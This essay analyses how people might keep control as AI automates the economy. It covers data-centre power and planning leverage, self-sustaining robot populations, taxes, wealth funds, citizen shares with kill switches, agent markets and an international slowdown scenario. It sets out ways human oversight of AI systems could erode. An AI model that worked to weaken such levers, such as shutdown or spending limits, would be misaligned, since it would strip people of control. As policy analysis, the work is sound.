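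Governments can block the use of energy, chips and land on the public's behalf. Planning authorities can reject a site, grid operators can delay a connection, and export rules can keep chips or software from leaving the country. According to Binder, the United States temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. Binder still doubts that regulation could stop an industrial explosion, because if one state banned the robots, investors would build in a neighboring state, and a country that allowed them would soon be far richer than one that did not.

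Moving to a neighbouring country is harder while essential equipment is scarce. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and the IEA warns that a few producers, notably in China, supply critical inputs for data centres' electrical equipment. A country that welcomes every data centre still has to buy this equipment, so the countries that supply it or its inputs have some influence. An automated economy that could produce everything it needed would not face this obstacle.

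These powers are also limited. A planning authority can decide whether a data centre is built beside a village, but not what the AI systems inside it will do.

### Signs that the hold is weakening

Some American developers are already building their own gas-fired power stations to avoid waiting for a grid connection. The IEA expects 15–27 gigawatts of such plants to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. They are expensive because a reliable supply takes 30–70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs, and most developers would still prefer a grid connection. If most new data centres ran on their own power, grid operators could no longer delay them.

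Investors would lose their influence over AI companies' expansion if the companies earned enough to pay for all of it themselves. An early sign would be companies borrowing less while building faster every year. Planners would be losing their influence if projects they rejected regularly went ahead elsewhere within a year or two, or if governments began to exempt data centres from local approval.

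Whether people keep control depends less on how many robots exist than on how many the robots can make without people. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) distinguishes a robot population that depends on human-run industry from one that can sustain itself. A self-sustaining population could come long before robots outnumber people. A million robots that depended on human miners and chip makers would leave people with more control than 10,000 that could build their own replacements, along with the mines, chip factories and power stations they needed.

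People also need to be able to take back resources they have handed over. Some grid operators could offer data centres a faster connection to the grid in return for using less power when supplies are short. On a freezing evening, such an operator could cut off a data centre to keep homes heated. If contracts, lobbying or dependence on the data centre's AI systems made operators afraid to do this, people would have lost much of their physical control, even if they still owned the power station.

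## Which measures would keep people in control?

Proposals for an AI economy differ in whether they protect people's income, their ownership of capital, or their power to decide what the machines do. Ownership and power do not always go together. For example, a grid operator can cut off the electricity to a data centre it does not own, while many of the data centre's shareholders have no power over it.

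### What a cash payment secures

In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, Tabarrok (2026) calculates how large a transfer would keep workers as well off as they would have been without AI. Without AI, GDP per person grows by 2% a year and workers receive 60% of GDP. In the most dramatic scenario with AI, GDP per person grows by 10% a year, but workers' share falls to 22.9% after ten years. Workers would then need about 28.2% of the larger economy to match what they would have earned without AI, so a transfer of 5.3% of GDP closes the gap. If growth had stayed at 2%, the same fall in workers' share would require a transfer of 37.1% of GDP.

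The transfer looks affordable, but it only restores workers' income to what it would have been without AI, while income from capital is 3.8 times what it would have been. Recipients get no shares or votes in AI companies. They can influence the companies only through the government, which could also cancel the payment, cutting workers' income by about 19%.

*Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay for Google DeepMind's DeepMind Institute, assesses eleven policies, judging their effects on people's welfare and resilience separately from their effects on people's agency and democratic power. It also considers whether each policy would last across different scenarios and how feasible it is.

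Google DeepMind's *Economic Policy for AGI* uses an automated evaluation by several AI agents to compare 24 labour, welfare and tax measures in conditions ranging from mild disruption to an economy without human work. It recommends a "least regret" strategy built on a negative income tax, which pays people more the less they earn. For example, a government might guarantee $20,000 a year and withdraw 50 cents for each dollar of wages. Someone earning $20,000 would then receive $10,000, and someone earning $40,000 would receive nothing. Payments would grow automatically as wages fell, so the government would not have to predict how much work AI would take. This advantage is real but concerns only income, and an evaluation by AI agents cannot replace a trial of the policy.

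### Taxes on capital, computing and automation

Korinek and Lockwood expect today's main taxes to stop raising enough revenue, one after another. Taxes on wages would fall short first, when people no longer earn much. Taxes on consumption would fall short later, if AI systems use most of what the economy produces. Governments would then have to raise most of their revenue by taxing capital.

A capital tax could work like a property tax. At a rate of 2%, a company with $10 billion of robots and chips would owe $200 million a year, whether or not it made a profit. In the leakage model, this kind of transfer stops people's share from falling towards zero. But the company could put its next factory in a country without the tax.

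A token tax would be harder to escape by moving. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and *Position* proposes a surcharge on token use, collected at the point of sale. If a French firm buys €1,000 of AI services from a company with servers in Texas, a 5% tax brings France €50. Irwin, Wu and Barez, in *Token Taxes*, stress that the tax raises revenue where customers use AI, wherever the model runs. But a company using its own model makes no sale, so an AI company could avoid the tax by designing drugs itself instead of selling AI to drug companies, unless officials also measured its internal use.

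Other taxes are meant to change what firms do. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), firms automate too much because each one ignores the sales that its layoffs take from the others. Suppose there are ten identical firms. Replacing one worker saves a firm $10,000 a year, but the worker then spends less, which costs each of the ten firms $1,500. The firm that automates gains $8,500, and the other nine together lose $13,500. If all ten firms replace a worker, each saves $10,000 but loses $15,000, leaving it $5,000 worse off.

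An automation tax of $13,500 per replaced worker would make the firm pay for the losses it causes other firms. A basic income would not change the firm's decision, because people receive it with or without a job, so a dismissed worker's spending still falls by the same amount. A tax on capital income would not change the decision either, because it takes the same fraction of profits whether or not the firm automates. Retraining workers and giving them shares help only partly in this model.

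The case for an automation tax is weaker if owners spend or invest what their firms save by automating, because that money still reaches other firms. Trammell and Imas discussed with Patel why a collapse in demand is unlikely.

### Who would vote the shares

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) arranges proposals for sharing wealth by how much control over capital they give citizens.

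| Scheme | What people receive | Who votes the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of capital | The existing owners |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the government | The existing owners |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or public services | The state |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Citizens, if the shares carry votes |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Shares, and devices that can stop particular machines | Citizens, who can also stop the machines |

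A government could build a wealth fund by taxing AI companies in shares instead of cash. If a company with 100 million shares issued another 10 million to the fund, the fund would own about 9% of it. Trammell and Ho point out that the fund would keep its dividends and votes if the company moved, whereas a tax authority might lose its revenue. Alaska's fund pays dividends to residents, while Norway's helps to finance public services. OpenAI has proposed a fund that would give every American a stake in the growth from AI, but its proposal doesn't specify a tax rate.

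A fund's control over a company depends on the kind of shares it holds. Anthropic's founders have 50.1% of the general votes, so they could still outvote a fund that bought every ordinary share. The fund also answers to the state, so citizens control it only as long as they control the government.

Universal basic capital avoids the second problem by giving the shares directly to citizens, but citizens might sell their votes. Suppose 100 million people each receive one voting share, and a billionaire offers to swap it for a non-voting share plus $10. One vote will almost never decide anything, so most people have good reason to accept. For about $500 million, the billionaire gets a majority of the votes and everyone else loses their say. A law could ban such sales, as some proposals for universal basic capital would. It could also let a minority of shareholders veto certain changes.

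Governments could instead pay people cash and let them buy shares if they wanted control. Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons not to rely on this: people might save too little, concentrated ownership could threaten everyone else's freedom, and a large fund can make investments that small savers can't.

Kill switches come closest to replacing the strike. If 1,000 citizens each had a switch for one thousandth of a port's cranes, 300 of them could stop 30% of its work in protest, and the port's owners would have to negotiate. But a criminal might steal the switches, or a few citizens might demand money to leave the port alone. Trammell and Ho admit that the risks would be immense for critical infrastructure, and they present the idea partly to show how far control over capital could go.

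The US federal government has taken a small step towards universal basic capital by making the first deposit in investment accounts for newborns. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes extending these accounts in stages to all working-age adults and funding them partly with shares in AI companies. It wants to start before jobs disappear because the accounts need time to grow. If investments return 20% a year, an account opened ten years later needs about six times the deposit to reach the same value. Anthropic concedes that the accounts could not make up for permanent job losses if those came soon. It also describes the accounts as a financial stake, so they would not necessarily give their holders votes.

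### Designing markets for AI agents

People could also influence an AI economy by setting the rules under which AI agents trade. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies agent markets by whether they arise without a plan (emergent) or are designed for a purpose (intentional). It also classifies them by whether money and problems can pass easily between them and the human economy (permeable) or are sealed off from it.

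"Virtual Agent Economies" argues that AI agents are on course to join the existing economy without anyone planning it, and to trade freely with people. A crash among the agents could then spread to people's savings. A separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for dollars, would provide some insulation. A completely sealed market would be useless because nobody could get anything out of it.

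Their auction proposal adapts an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Everyone receives the same amount of agent currency, which their agents use to bid for shared resources such as computing time or data access. The result is fair if it passes what Dworkin called the envy test, meaning that nobody would rather have another person's purchases and leftover currency than their own.

Suppose a city offers 75 hours of computing during the day and 150 at night, and gives Ana, Ben and Carla 100 credits each. Ana can use only daytime hours. Ben values a daytime hour twice as much as a night hour, and Carla wants as many hours as possible. The auction prices settle at two credits for a daytime hour and one for a night hour.

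| User | Daytime hours | Night hours | Credits spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| Ben | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Carla | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Nobody prefers anyone else's bundle, although Ben would be equally happy with any of the three. The prices depended on what the three users wanted, and wealth gave nobody extra influence.

An agent that bids badly can spoil this. If Carla's agent wrongly bids only for daytime hours, the price of those hours rises to about 2.67 credits. Carla gets 37.5 daytime hours, and Ben gets all 150 night hours, which Carla would much rather have had. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that better agents may bid more effectively and that people without agents could miss out.

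The auction also requires a ban on buying credits with dollars. Without one, a rich Ana could take every daytime hour despite the equal starting budgets. Someone must also supply the computing time. A company that owns its chips would normally rather sell their time for dollars than auction it to people with free credits, so the auction needs public computers or a law that makes companies contribute. Sam Altman has suggested "universal basic compute", under which everyone would receive a share of a powerful AI system's computing capacity to use, sell or donate.

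Séb Krier has argued for a different measure, AI agents that bargain directly on behalf of individuals. Such agents could reduce the costs that Coase identified in using markets. Suppose a data centre's generators keep 500 neighbours awake, each of whom would pay $50 a year for quiet. Together they would pay $25,000 a year, more than the $15,000 a year that quieter generators would cost. Organising 500 people is too much trouble, but their agents could reach a deal in minutes.

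Krier's approach would let people settle many disputes that politicians never address, but it works best for those who already have rights or wealth. If a data centre's neighbours have a legal right to quiet, the data centre must pay them or fix the noise. If they have no such right, they must pay the data centre for quiet, and those without money have nothing to offer. The auction, by contrast, tries to equalise bargaining power before people negotiate.

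### Limits on delegation

Limits on what AI agents may do alone protect people's power to decide, but they don't give people income or property. Firms could require a person's approval for large decisions, but the rule would have to cover total spending, because an agent that needs approval only for payments above $1 million could spend $10 million in 20 payments of $500,000. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring extra approval for high bids in their auction.

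Some critics of economic growth would cap the total resources available to AI rather than each agent's spending, because caps on individual agents don't limit what all agents use together.

A ban on self-owned AI would ensure that a person or a human-run organisation owned everything an agent controlled. Denying AI legal personhood doesn't achieve this if software can run a company with no human members. An effective ban would also require every company to have people who could change its instructions and spend its money.

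Making a named person liable for an AI agent's actions gives that person a reason to inspect its work and, if necessary, shut it down. If a fraud earns a firm $5 million and the fine is $2 million, the firm may accept the fine, but a director who could go to prison may stop the fraud. The firm might respond by paying a stranger $50,000 a year to take the blame, so the law would have to require that the named person be able to inspect the agent's work and shut it down.

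### When keeping control means growing more slowly

Any of these measures could leave a country weaker than a rival that grows faster without it. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One keeps people in charge of major investments and grows by 15% a year, while the other lets AI systems make those decisions and grows by 20%. After 20 years, the first country's economy is 16 times its original size but only 43% the size of its rival's. Its people may be content with that, but they are in trouble if the rival uses its size to threaten them, outbids them for chips and fuel, or draws away their companies.

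Countries could keep making cash payments despite this competition. If the transfer in Tabarrok's scenario reduced only owners' spending on themselves, growth would hardly change. If it reduced only investment, in an economy that invests 40% of its output, annual growth might fall from 10% to a little under 9%. Token taxes would suit the slower country better than taxes on capital, because foreign companies would have to pay them too.

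A wealth fund protects income even better, because it can buy shares in companies in the faster-growing country. Citizens could then profit from growth they had refused to allow at home. They would gain little power, though, since the rival government could ignore foreign shareholders' votes or seize their shares. Kill switches, by contrast, would give citizens leverage over machines at home but would probably drive new investment abroad.

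Competition weakens limits on delegation to AI more than it weakens other measures. Anthropic argues that a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market" to the rest. If unemployment reached about 10%, Anthropic would support government rules and incentives to manage the pace of job losses, provided they applied to every firm. A national law can remove the disadvantage of slowing down among domestic firms, and it can bind foreign firms that want to sell in the country, but it can't protect exporters from less restricted rivals elsewhere.

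In markets of AI agents, too, a participant can adopt some measures alone but not others. A city can auction its own computing time whatever other cities do. But no single participant can seal off a whole agent economy, because each trader gains by connecting to the outside.

| Measure | Can one country adopt it alone? | State of play in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | Yes | Rich countries already pay pensions and other benefits |
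| Wealth funds | Yes | Alaska and Norway have funds built on oil |
| Capital for every citizen | Yes | The US seeds accounts at birth, but covering all adults is only a proposal |
| Token and automation taxes | Yes, though firms may move or produce in-house | Proposals |
| Equal-budget auctions for agents | Yes, for resources the public controls | A proposal |
| Bans on AI legal personhood or ownership | Yes, though agents could hold assets abroad | Idaho, North Dakota and Utah deny AI personhood, and an Ohio ban on ownership is pending |
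| Automatic limits on software's decisions | Yes, within its own markets | US brokers must check orders before sending them to an exchange |

Many countries have no leading AI companies to restrain, so they may not face a choice between control and faster growth. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie, expects the countries that own the best AI to pull further ahead while the rest remain customers with little leverage. He wants middle powers to build their own models together, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. Korinek considers the distribution of income between countries the most severe part of the problem. For example, an American wealth fund would owe nothing to a factory worker in Bangladesh who lost a job to American AI.

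### Plan A

The most ambitious answer to the hard case is to get the rival to slow down too. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a scenario called Plan A in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. As a result, companies build it in 2040 instead of 2030.

Under the deal, all AI research becomes public, so each country can see what the others are doing and dozens of companies can catch up with the leaders. The countries also adopt "mutually assured compute destruction", which threatens the computing power a country would need to win a race. AI Futures Project presents the plan as a recommendation and its consequences as predictions.

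AI Futures Project takes the problem of slower growth seriously and does not expect any leading company to slow down by itself. It also argues that even if one company's AI were perfectly obedient, a tiny group of people would be in charge of the world's only superintelligences. The plan relies on public research and many competitors to prevent that. It assumes that companies will keep investing when they can't keep their discoveries secret, and that governments will accept a long delay in return for safety.

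Both governments would be strongly tempted to cheat. If superintelligence raised growth from 3% to 20% a year, a country that secretly built it at the start of the ten-year delay would end up with an economy 4.6 times as large as one that kept to the deal. Inspectors would have to find hidden data centres, and a laboratory that discovered how to build superintelligence with few chips might escape detection. Under Plan A, the deal must last until researchers have learned how to align superintelligence, but it need not be permanent.
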